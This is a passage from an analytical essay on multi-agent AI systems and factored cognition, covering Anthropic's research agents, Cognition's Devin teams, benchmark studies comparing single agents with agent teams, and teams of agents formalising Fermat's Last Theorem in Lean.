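- clear boundaries for the task

Goldhaber had drawn the lesson about the answer's format from Ought's relay. The lead agent also needed help judging how much effort to put into a question. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The prompts now contain rules of thumb: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

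These rules slightly weaken the main reason to count the system as a test of factored cognition, which is that the lead agent chooses how to divide the work. The agents in OpenAI's puzzle and book projects couldn't do that, and the lead agent does it for questions that nobody at Anthropic has seen. But engineers wrote down much of the general skill of dividing research after watching it go wrong. The division also has only one level, because the subagents don't delegate.

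The system met the other conditions to varying degrees. Budgets weren't small, since 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words, or more than nine hours of human reading. Subtasks were self-contained when the question was a set of look-ups and the brief was good. The agents communicated mostly by message, although subagents could also save long results elsewhere and send back a pointer, much as Ought's Mosaic allowed. The citations let a person check most claims by opening a page, but they don't help anyone notice omissions, which were also the errors Ought's judges missed most often.

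### Two birds in the wrong style

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* the day before Anthropic's post appeared. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of Yan's post, its first principle is that agents should share full traces, meaning everything an agent has read, thought and done, and not just individual messages. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

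Yan's example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. An orchestrator assigns the moving background and pipes to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands its task and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces built on misunderstandings. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone.

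Anthropic's experience suggests that better briefs can fix the misreadings. But Yan also considers a case where both subagents receive the original request in full. They may still produce a bird and a background in completely different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing and each settles on a style while drawing rather than as a separate step.

Writing code involves many decisions like this. Suppose one worker writes a function that returns an empty value when it can't find a customer, and another writes code that expects an error message instead. Both choices are reasonable, but the program breaks. Yan also described a real case from 2024, when many coding tools had a large model explain an edit in words and a small model carry it out. The small model often made the wrong edit because the explanation was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, a single model more often did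 both.

This directly challenges the idea of self-contained subtasks, because a worker who has read everyone's full trace knows the whole project. Yan therefore recommended a single agent working in one continuous thread, with another model condensing the history when it grew too long.

A defender of factored cognition could reply that the orchestrator should settle the shared decisions first, putting the colours, the size of the bird and the strength of gravity in both briefs. That works for decisions the orchestrator foresees, but many come up only once the work has started. A worker then needs a way to ask, and the answer has to reach every worker it affects. In 2025, the lead agent in Anthropic's system couldn't steer its subagents while it waited for them to finish, and the subagents couldn't coordinate with one another.

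### How far Cognition has moved

*Devin can now Manage Devins* (Cognition, March 2026) introduced a main Devin that splits a large task among other Devins, each on its own virtual machine, then resolves any conflicts and compiles the results. Cognition's reason was close to Anthropic's. An agent loses focus when it handles too much in one session, while a worker that starts fresh doesn't. Cognition suggested jobs similar to the board question, such as testing every page of an application or replacing a set of icons across a large codebase. The main Devin can read the full record of each worker's session and uses it to divide the next task better. Cognition kept Yan's full traces but passes them up to the main Devin, while the workers start with little context.

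A month later Yan explained the change in a new post. Multi-agent systems did work, but only what Cognition called "a narrower class", in which many agents may read, review and advise, but only one at a time changes the code. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises three arrangements that Cognition had tried.

In the first, one Devin writes code and a second reviews it without seeing the instructions or how the first one arrived at the code. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58 per cent of them are severe. Cognition had argued for sharing as much context as possible, so this success is surprising. Cognition thinks the reviewer does well because models make worse decisions as their context fills up, and the reviewer hasn't spent hours reading files and fixing errors. A reviewer that doesn't know the instructions may also question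 something insecure that the user asked for. Some of its objections are out of place, so the first Devin, which knows what the user wanted, decides which ones to act on, whereas Ought's judges had nobody to do this for them.

In the second arrangement, a small, fast model can consult a larger one, and this has gone less well. The small model has to recognise when it needs help, and Cognition's SWE-1.5 often didn't know when to ask or what to ask about. Cognition got better results by sending the larger model the entire conversation and encouraging broad questions such as "what should I do?" instead of narrow ones. That is awkward for factored cognition, which depends mostly on skill at asking good narrow questions. A newer small model did better, but not as well as Cognition wanted. Pairs of leading models from different companies did well because each could hand over the kinds of work the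 other was better at.

The third is the manager with a team, which by then was handling jobs that take a week and produce several separate code changes. The workers write code in parallel here, so "single-threaded" presumably applies within each piece of work and not across the project. Cognition says the unsolved problems are about communication, including how a worker should tell others about a discovery that changes their tasks. Yan predicted that difficulty in the Flappy Bird argument. Cognition now regards it as something to fix, partly by training models for it, rather than a reason to avoid teams. It still dismisses loose networks of agents that negotiate with each other, and prefers a hierarchy. In November 2026 it went further in the same direction with Devin Bots. Shao (2026) reports in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* that they can oversee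 software projects for days or weeks.

### Folding subagents back in

While Cognition was adding agents, Anthropic was advising some of its customers to remove them. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), published in October, describes a pattern among large companies in which each team builds an agent for its own product and the company then puts an orchestrator on top, so the system mirrors the organisation chart. One company had a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service agent. The subagents made the service slow, and it was hard to keep their tone consistent.

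Anthropic recommends replacing many such subagents with one agent that has "skills", which are packages of instructions it loads only when a task calls for them. The agent can temporarily act as the returns specialist, so the customer isn't handed to a subagent that hasn't seen the conversation. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent with skills frequently gave better results than either a team of subagents or one agent with every instruction in a single long prompt, and it often cost less and answered faster. Anthropic gives no figures for this claim, and its examples come from customers whose original designs were probably poor.

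Anthropic says that the model no longer needed much of the structure in these systems. Christiano and colleagues had warned that dividing a problem can be inefficient, and a single instance of a better model can handle a wider range of problems without dividing them. Some current models also tend to delegate too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes a section for developers whose agents start more subagents than a task needs.

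Anthropic still reserves subagents for three situations:

- One agent's performance measurably declines because its context has filled up.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context window that the system can discard afterwards.
- One agent struggles to choose among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

Anthropic still cites the research system as an example of subagents used well. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. This favours the message-only tree, at least for getting work done with 2026 models.

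### Protecting the orchestrator's memory

Two of Anthropic's three reasons concern what fills up a context window. Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks managing this is the main purpose of subagents. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a session in which Claude Code ran four subagents on a program. Three of them took about twelve, seven and five and a half minutes, so running them in parallel roughly halved the time. But the session had become hard to follow, and Garg stopped to find out why.

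The orchestrator had suggested checking on the subagents, and the tool it used for this twice copied a subagent's entire raw transcript into the main conversation, adding tens of thousands of tokens each time. The subagents existed partly to keep that material out, and once it was in, it stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn. Garg argues that a bigger context window doesn't solve the problem, because the clutter competes for the model's attention even when there is plenty of room.

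Two of the four subagents had also been working on the same part of the program. Each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before it could start. Garg concluded that it is better to group tasks by the knowledge they require than to divide work by the list of tasks. This rule fits the cases above well, since the 65 boards require almost no common background knowledge, while the bird and the pipes require nearly all the same knowledge.

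On this view, delegation is useful because it reduces how much information the orchestrator needs. Factored cognition emphasizes limits on the workers' information, whereas Garg's workers may have as much as the job requires. The orchestrator must still be well informed because only it keeps track of why earlier decisions were made, a role that nobody in Ought's tree has for longer than fifteen minutes.

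Garg turned the lessons into standing instructions. The orchestrator should normally start two to four subagents at a time, reconsider the division if it wants five or more, and never fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question. These numbers suited one kind of work on one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and Garg doesn't claim they apply generally. The evidence is also thin because the orchestrator ranked the transcripts as the largest use of tokens when reviewing its own session, and Garg had no token counts to check this against. He calls the idea that subagents are mainly a way to protect memory a belief, not a measurement.

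## A controlled comparison of ways to arrange agents

Anthropic tested its research team on questions that suit a team, against a single agent that probably used about a quarter of the tokens. To find out when dividing the work costs more than it yields, somebody has to try the same arrangements on tasks that may not suit them, with every arrangement on the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six sets of tasks. Each model worked in five arrangements:

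- One agent works alone, for at most ten rounds of thinking and using tools.
- Three independent agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- A central orchestrator gives work to three subagents and reads their results, for up to five rounds.
- Three peers discuss the task over three rounds and settle on an answer.
- A hybrid has an orchestrator and also lets the subagents message each other.

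That would make 270 combinations, but Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 too early for two of the task sets, which left 260.

All the arrangements used the same prompts and tools, and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took about seven turns, so it had roughly 670 tokens for each. The orchestrated team took about 28 turns, with 170 tokens for each, and the hybrid took 44, with about 110. On a fixed budget, a team that exchanges messages therefore has fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn.

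Equal budgets are a harder test than amplification requires, because an orchestrator and three subagents have to share the budget of a single agent. A team that loses this comparison could still win if each member had a full budget.

### Company filings and crafting recipes

| Benchmark | Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Central orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 35% | 55% | 63% |
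| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench | Office jobs such as email and calendars | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Kim and colleagues report these results as relative changes, so the rise from 35 to 63 per cent on Finance Agent appears as a gain of 80.8 per cent, and the fall from 57 to 17 per cent on PlanCraft as a loss of 70 per cent. Agents that discussed the task as peers did slightly better than the orchestrator on web search (35 per cent) and office jobs (66 per cent). Across all the teams and tasks, using several agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3 per cent.

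The finance questions divide much as Anthropic's question about company boards did. One subagent reads the regulatory news, another reads the company's filings, and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another, and in Kim and colleagues' example it took seven turns and covered none of the tasks in enough depth.

A single agent crafts a diorite wall in Minecraft in three steps: it looks up the recipe, puts the diorite in the grid and crafts the wall. The orchestrated team assigned one subagent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third subagent had substantial work to do. Kim and colleagues rate the finance and crafting tasks as almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), but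 the important difference between them is whether one step must finish before another can start.

The loss on PlanCraft is partly due to the orchestrator's poor judgement. It could have given the whole job to one subagent, which would have taken only a message or two. Anthropic's early lead agents also divided simple questions unnecessarily. Bad division by an orchestrator is still evidence about factored cognition, because the hypothesis depends on workers being able to tell useful divisions from useless ones.

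### Errors with and without a coordinator

Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures caused. They put this "error amplification" at 17.2 times the single-agent level for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the central orchestrator.

These error amplification figures don't measure how many more tasks each arrangement failed. One agent failed 53 per cent of the tasks, so no arrangement could have failed 17 times as many. Independent agents failed 63 per cent, about 1.2 times as many, and the orchestrated team failed 54 per cent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other differences between arrangements, error amplification by itself didn't significantly predict performance.

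Still, the orchestrator did catch mistakes. In 16 to 25 per cent of cases, a single agent overlooked something it had already established, compared with 8 per cent for the orchestrated team. The orchestrator could compare its subagents' work, whereas the independent agents' outputs were just pasted together at the end. Majority voting, which MAKER relied on, would have been a much better use of three independent attempts, so the independent agents' poor results here are only weak evidence about agents that vote.

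Coordination also introduces errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These appeared in 1.8 per cent of cases with an orchestrator, 3.2 per cent with peers and 12.4 per cent in the hybrid, where subagents communicated with both an orchestrator and each other.

### Where the 45 per cent rule comes from

The study is best known for the rule of thumb that adding agents helps if a single agent gets less than about 45 per cent of the tasks right, and hurts if it gets more. The journal version (2026) is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

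The intuition is that a team can improve only on the tasks that one agent fails. If one agent scores 80 per cent, a team has 20 points to gain and 80 to lose, and coordination takes extra work either way. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a simple model of how this could happen when agents discuss their answers. Suppose each round of discussion turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability a, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the answers are right initially, the round gains a(1 − p) and loses bp, so discussion hurts when p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 18 per cent and b = 22 per cent, the threshold is 45 per cent. If a better model abandons only 5 per cent of its right answers, the threshold rises to 78 per cent. On this account, there is no reason to expect the same threshold for all models.

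Kim and colleagues got their figure by fitting an equation to the 260 results. In the equation, the effect of having more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × s, where s is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at s = 0.17, which they convert to a score of about 45 per cent. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 is held fixed, the effect could reach zero anywhere from a third of a standard deviation below the average to two-thirds above it.

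The 0.236 isn't secure either. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, so many are near-repeats of each other, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the term was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The single agent's score remained significant, which they treat as confirming the rule, but its coefficient is positive. This means teams do better on tasks that one agent does well on, which is unsurprising and doesn't establish a point where teams stop helping.

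The averages in the table don't follow the rule closely. A single agent scored below 45 per cent on three benchmarks, but the orchestrator gave a large gain on only one of them and lowered the score on Terminal-Bench. The rule did better in a separate check, correctly predicting for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark whether the best of the four teams would beat a single agent. Each pair had only 20 tasks, so a typical score was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction.

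### Tests with newer models

Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone and 48 in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3 Flash from 34 to 48, so the weaker single agents gained more, as the rule predicts. The fitted equation had picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the held-out cases in the original data, but for all three new models it chose the hybrid, with a predicted score of 56 per cent. The hybrids scored 39, 44 and 40, and in each case an orchestrator or a group of peers did better.

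In October 2026, Yang and Shi (2026) reported a more demanding test, whose plan they had published in advance, in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* They ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent worked with the database and a third advised on company policy. Each conversation had an enforced limit of four times the number of tokens that was enough for a single agent in three-quarters of its conversations.

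Even with this allowance, the team scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. The largest gap was at the telephone company, where Gemini 3 Flash resolved 91 per cent of cases alone and 11 per cent as a team. The team ran out of tokens in about two-thirds of those conversations. In the two combinations where a single agent clearly scored below 45 per cent, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens, which falls short of even amplification's minimum standard.

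Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in the test. The orchestrator had to give orders to the database agent without seeing a description of its tools. Only a quarter of the orders to change something went through exactly as written, and 13 per cent named a tool that didn't exist. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised the share that went through as written to 72 per cent, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the whole experiment. The results are therefore good evidence that a badly informed orchestrator can ruin a capable model's work, but weak evidence about the 45 per cent rule.

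Yang and Shi also warn that luck can bias tests of any such rule. If a single agent gets lucky on a small set of tasks, its score is too high and the team's gain over it is too small, so high scores will go with low gains even if the team helps every model equally. To avoid this, they measured each model's ability by its scores at the other two companies. They could not detect a relationship between ability and gain, but their data could not rule out a strong one.

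*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares a plain agent on machine-learning engineering with versions that could delegate to subagents, run three copies in parallel or broadcast messages between the copies. When each had 24 hours, none of the other versions did significantly better than the plain agent.

Newer models may also be better at delegating. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) asked models to organise small games among copies of themselves, such as a sealed-bid auction. When the copies had to run in the background, GPT-5.4 managed this in 9 of 24 attempts and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 22. If a team of nine-month-old models fails because its orchestrator delegates badly, that failure may therefore be weak evidence about the next generation. Nobody has yet published a comparison like that of Kim and colleagues using the strongest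 models of late 2026.

### What to put in the brief

In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator that can only start a subagent or finish with an answer. It chooses each subagent's instruction, background information, tools and model.

On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that call for web searches and reading files, a simple single agent running Gemini 3 Flash got 49 per cent right and the orchestrated system got 80. The orchestrated system cost 79 cents per question against 7 cents for the single agent, so this result is not a clear exception to the 45 per cent rule, which Kim and colleagues based on comparisons at equal budgets.

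Ruan and colleagues then changed only the background information that subagents received, on 50 of the questions. Subagents received only the instruction in one version, everything the orchestrator had seen in another, and relevant information that the orchestrator had selected and condensed in the third.

| Background given to subagents | Easy (19) | Medium (27) | Hard (4) | Total right (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
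| None | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 |
| Everything | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 |
| Selected by the orchestrator | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 |

The counts come from the percentages Ruan and colleagues report for each difficulty level. Those percentages give averages of 84, 84 and 92 per cent, but the paper lists them as 86, 84 and 96.

Sharing selected background worked best, as factored cognition would predict, and this is some evidence against Yan's early principle that agents should share full traces. But the difference is only four questions. Even if the selected version got four questions right that another version got wrong, and the reverse never happened, luck alone would produce that result one time in 16. The clearer result is that sharing everything was no better than sharing nothing, at least for questions that a subagent can often answer without knowing what came before. The result might differ for code,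 where workers' decisions have to fit together.

The quality of the orchestrator mattered more than the background. When Ruan and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and kept Gemini 3 Flash as the subagents, the score on the full benchmark fell from 80 to 57 per cent. After training on 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash delegating, the small model reached 68 per cent. A model can therefore learn from examples how to decide what to delegate. Ought had hoped to train models in a similar way, on recordings of people dividing up questions.

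### Teams that won at equal cost

Many reported gains from teamwork shrink or disappear against a stronger baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent, the team lost its advantage in 53 once the single agent could make several attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67 per cent of the time on average, and five agents debating for two rounds were right 71.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote among five attempts with no discussion was right 74.7 per cent of the time, and it took less computation because the debate starts with the same five answers and then adds a second round.

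A debate like this, with five agents and two rounds, takes ten model calls. In the second round each agent also reads the other four answers. If an answer is as long as the question, that reading uses as many tokens as another ten attempts. A fair comparison would therefore give the single agent about 20 attempts, not five.

The case for teams is stronger when the work doesn't fit in one context window. Kim and colleagues probably rarely tested this, because they used short budgets. *OrchBench* (2026) simulated agents with different context limits. Teams beat a single agent by 0.302 on the simulation's quality score when the limit was 16,000 tokens, but by only 0.007 when it was 128,000. Even with the larger limit, teams stayed well ahead on the largest problems, which had 100 subtasks and required a single agent to condense its notes 240 times on average.

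Some teams also beat a single agent that spends the same amount of money. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares a team led by Claude Haiku 4.5 with a single Haiku agent that kept revising its work until it had spent as much as the team. The team won on three of four tasks, but it could also use other models with different strengths, which may explain part of the gain.

The largest equal-cost gain comes from *AgentRadio* (2026), in which the agents keep track of each other's progress while they work. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved about 32 per cent of the long tasks tested. Keeping the best of six independent attempts raised this to 37.9 per cent at $17.76 per task, and dividing the work among agents that did not track each other's progress did about as well for less than a third of the price. Four agents that did track each other's progress solved 62.1 per cent for $19.45. Dividing the work therefore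 helped little until the agents could see what the others were doing, which the message-only tree rules out.

Systems that use equal compute don't always do equal work, though. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 did considerably better at data analysis with an orchestrator. When the researchers forced a single agent to make as many model calls as the orchestrated one, it typically ran one action and then repeated its answer until the calls ran out. On one benchmark it searched the web in 5 per cent of runs, compared with 98 per cent for the orchestrated agent. The orchestrator helped by getting the model to do the research at all, so a better prompt might have closed much of the gap.

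## Fermat's Last Theorem formalised by teams of agents

In August 2026, a team of agents at Anthropic used about six billion tokens, over a million times the average budget in Kim and colleagues' comparison, to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Earlier attempts had failed, and a much larger team later succeeded again in little more than a day. The attempts differ in how the agents kept track of each other's work, so they form a rough natural experiment, although other things also changed.

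Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of earlier work. Formalising it means rewriting all of this in a language such as Lean, including the steps that mathematicians skip as obvious. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had led a community project to do so since 2024, with a five-year grant.

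### Losing track of the project

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalising mathematics, wanted to see how far Claude could get. According to Anthropic, several initial attempts failed. The agents made some progress but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, Peng's lab at Columbia, adds that they duplicated work.

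The project was too large for any agent to keep track of what the others had proved, what they were working on and what was still missing. The proof that eventually succeeded has about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each statement takes 100 tokens, the list alone comes to about three million tokens, three times what a context window of a million tokens can hold. Some of Ought's relay players had the same difficulty keeping track of each other's work on a ten-page document.

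### How an agent splits a theorem

The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics that Peng and collaborators at Columbia had designed. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the platform works with a theorem about cubes. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that if you pick more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one of them must have √n or more chosen neighbours. For example, if you pick any five of the eight corners of an ordinary cube, one of them must be next to at least two of the others.

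Huang's proof uses a table of numbers, or matrix, with a row and a column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if the two corners are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The proof needs three facts about the eigenvalues of such tables, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches things:

- The largest eigenvalue is never greater than the largest number of neighbours that any corner has.
- If you choose the signs the way Huang did, half of the eigenvalues for the whole cube are √n and the other half are −√n.
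- Deleting rows and columns can lower the eigenvalues only so far (Cauchy's interlace theorem). If you delete fewer than half of the corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.

Deleting the corners you didn't pick therefore leaves a largest eigenvalue of at least √n, so some remaining corner has at least that many neighbours. On Prove2Me, agents divide the work like this:

1. An agent posts the theorem's statement in Lean, with a plain-language description and a placeholder where the proof should go.
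2. An agent, perhaps a different one, posts a proof that relies on other statements on the platform, whether or not anyone has proved them yet. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. Lean checks that the theorem follows if those statements are true.
3. Each unproved statement becomes a task of its own. Any agent can prove it, split it in the same way, or prove that it is false.
4. When the last missing piece has a proof, the platform marks the theorem above it as proved, and so on up to the top.

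The platform stores all this as a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent looking for work queries the graph for unproved pieces that are ready, so it doesn't need to remember the project.

In an ordinary Lean project, changing a file forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents who edit the same files get in each other's way. Prove2Me keeps each statement and proof in a separate file. An agent can prove Cauchy's theorem, and have the proof checked, without downloading Huang's theorem, while another agent finishes the argument that relies on Cauchy's. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so neither agent can break the other's work by changing one. When agents formalised Huang's theorem, one proposed a sketch that relied on a false statement. A second agent disproved the statement, and the first posted a new version with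 the missing condition.

Agents can also search the descriptions for existing results, so one lemma can serve several larger theorems. In Ought's tree, a worker must work out an answer from scratch even if someone in another branch already has it.

### Eleven days in August

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day record of the second attempt, which began on 7 August. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's that the proof depends on. Dozens of agents wrote, checked and proved the intermediate statements. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth, and they proved the last open statement on the evening of 17 August. The result was 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib,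 the main community library of Lean proofs. Excluding boilerplate, about 7 per cent of it came from the failed attempts.

The agents were bad at judging how long parts of the proof would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. Another step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes. The agent responsible explained that a proof it had written earlier in the run already contained the hard part. A worker who starts fresh every fifteen minutes would have had to search for that proof, and might not have recognised it.

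Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, because a false statement makes every sketch that relies on it useless. These checks caught several false statements early, but the reviewers also made mistakes. On the last evening, after another agent objected, a reviewer found that it had approved a false lemma. It had cancelled a multiplication from both sides of an equation where this wasn't allowed. On a clock face, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so the doubling can't be cancelled. Earlier that day, an agent had disproved another approved lemma by computing a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

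Ought's judges also approved false steps, and those mistakes produced wrong answers because the judges' verdicts were the final result. In the Fermat project, a mistaken review could waste time but couldn't let a false step into the proof, because Lean had to accept the proof of every step.

### Why a lemma is such a good subtask

A Lean lemma comes very close to Goldhaber and Evans's strict standard for a self-contained subtask. Its statement contains every assumption and the exact conclusion, so an agent can prove Cauchy's theorem without knowing about Huang's cubes. Agents who use a lemma need to know only that it has a proof, so those who relied on one 7,300-line proof in the Fermat project didn't have to read any of it. Unlike OpenAI's book summaries, a proved lemma can't lose anything that the next step needs, because the next step uses only the statement.

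This also explains why Yan's argument against teams has less force here. Unlike the style of a bird or a background, the way one agent proves a lemma doesn't affect the other agents. The argument still applies to definitions and statements. Chen and colleagues point out that two agents may formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways, so neither can use the other's version. To prevent this, the person who starts a Prove2Me project can fix a list of milestones, each with one official formal statement that everyone works from.

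Automatic checking matters as much as clear statements. If each of 29,500 theorems had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, about 30 would be wrong, and the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. MAKER used voting to keep small error rates from adding up, but voting works only if each call is right more often than not. Lean checks each proof, so agents can submit many wrong proofs of a lemma and need only one correct one.

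Lean also guards against the obfuscated arguments that the debate researchers could not overcome. An agent that hid one false claim among 1,024 plausible ones would have to prove them all, and it would fail to prove the false one.

Checking every piece separately doesn't guarantee that the whole is proved. If the proof of A relies on B and the proof of B relies on A, each passes its own check, but neither has been proved. About 25 minutes after the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, an agent cautioned the team that the platform checks statements one at a time. The proof passed the acceptance test, which recompiled everything independently, matched each proof to its statement and checked that the dependency graph had no loops.

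Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43 per cent of proved statements faithful to the originals. In the Fermat project, this matters only for the final theorem, because anything that follows from a validly proved intermediate statement is true, even if that statement is odd. A program confirmed that the final theorem's statement matches Mathlib's version. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool. He also inspected roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, in case the agents had exploited a bug in Lean, and concluded that this was extremely unlikely.

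### A thousand agents with a database

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported a third attempt, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer the work. Anthropic told one lead agent to split the problem into parts and assign them. It told 999 helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own copy of Lean and Mathlib and its own branch in Git, a system for combining changes to shared files. The agents submitted finished proofs to the shared main branch, where a grader checked them.

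Agents also shared a database, which they used to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. If 1,000 copies of one model read the same list of open tasks, many will probably choose the same one. A database can process competing claims in order, so the first agent gets the task and the others see that it is taken.

Anthropic supplied:

- 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones, each with a one-line description
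- the definitions that those statements use
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph | Git and a database |
| Statements supplied | The final theorem | The final theorem and 59 milestones |
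| Human steering | Occasional priorities | None, apart from 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The November team finished about nine times as fast. The Next Web estimated that the August run cost $300,000, using Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million output tokens. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40, which would put the November run at about $80,000. Both estimates leave out input tokens, and Anthropic's own costs are lower than its list prices.

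The third attempt is weak evidence that Prove2Me was unnecessary, because the November team had a newer model and started with much more. The August agents began with one line and had to decide which intermediate results to aim for, while the November agents received 59 of them. The supplied definitions also settled many decisions on which agents might otherwise have disagreed. Some of the saving in tokens probably came from not having to prove the 47 lemmas again, but it is harder to say how much they helped, because a single lemma can rest on thousands of others.

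The comparison between the first and second attempts has similar problems. Anthropic's account doesn't establish The Next Web's claim that the platform was the only variable. The August run also had a new harness (the software that gives the model tools and instructions) and could reuse proofs from the failed attempts. Still, Anthropic and DAPLab both blame the early failures on the agents losing track of the project, which the graph directly addressed. The safest conclusion is that a large team needs a reliable shared record of what it has finished and what remains. The November run suggests that an ordinary database can provide this, at least when the team also has a good list of milestones.

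Smaller projects on Prove2Me don't separate the platform's effect from the model's either. Six agents formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines. Before Prove2Me, another group had used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines from a combinatorics textbook in a week. Chen and colleagues put the costs at $400 and $100,000, but the first project used flat-rate subscriptions and the second paid for metered use. The six agents also ran newer models, and the books differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues say that separating the two effects would require changing only the harness and keeping the model fixed.

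Hardware also limits how many agents can work at once. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine made a team of 1,000 possible.

### Large budgets and a shared record

Neither successful attempt limited its agents to small amounts of work. In November, the average agent produced about two million output tokens, or some 1.5 million words. The August team used about 200,000 output tokens per theorem, including failed attempts, so even one theorem took far more work than a person could do in fifteen minutes. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would have needed almost two years to write the August team's output. Dividing the work made the project feasible mainly by letting agents work in parallel, which doesn't require limiting what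 any of them knows about the whole project.

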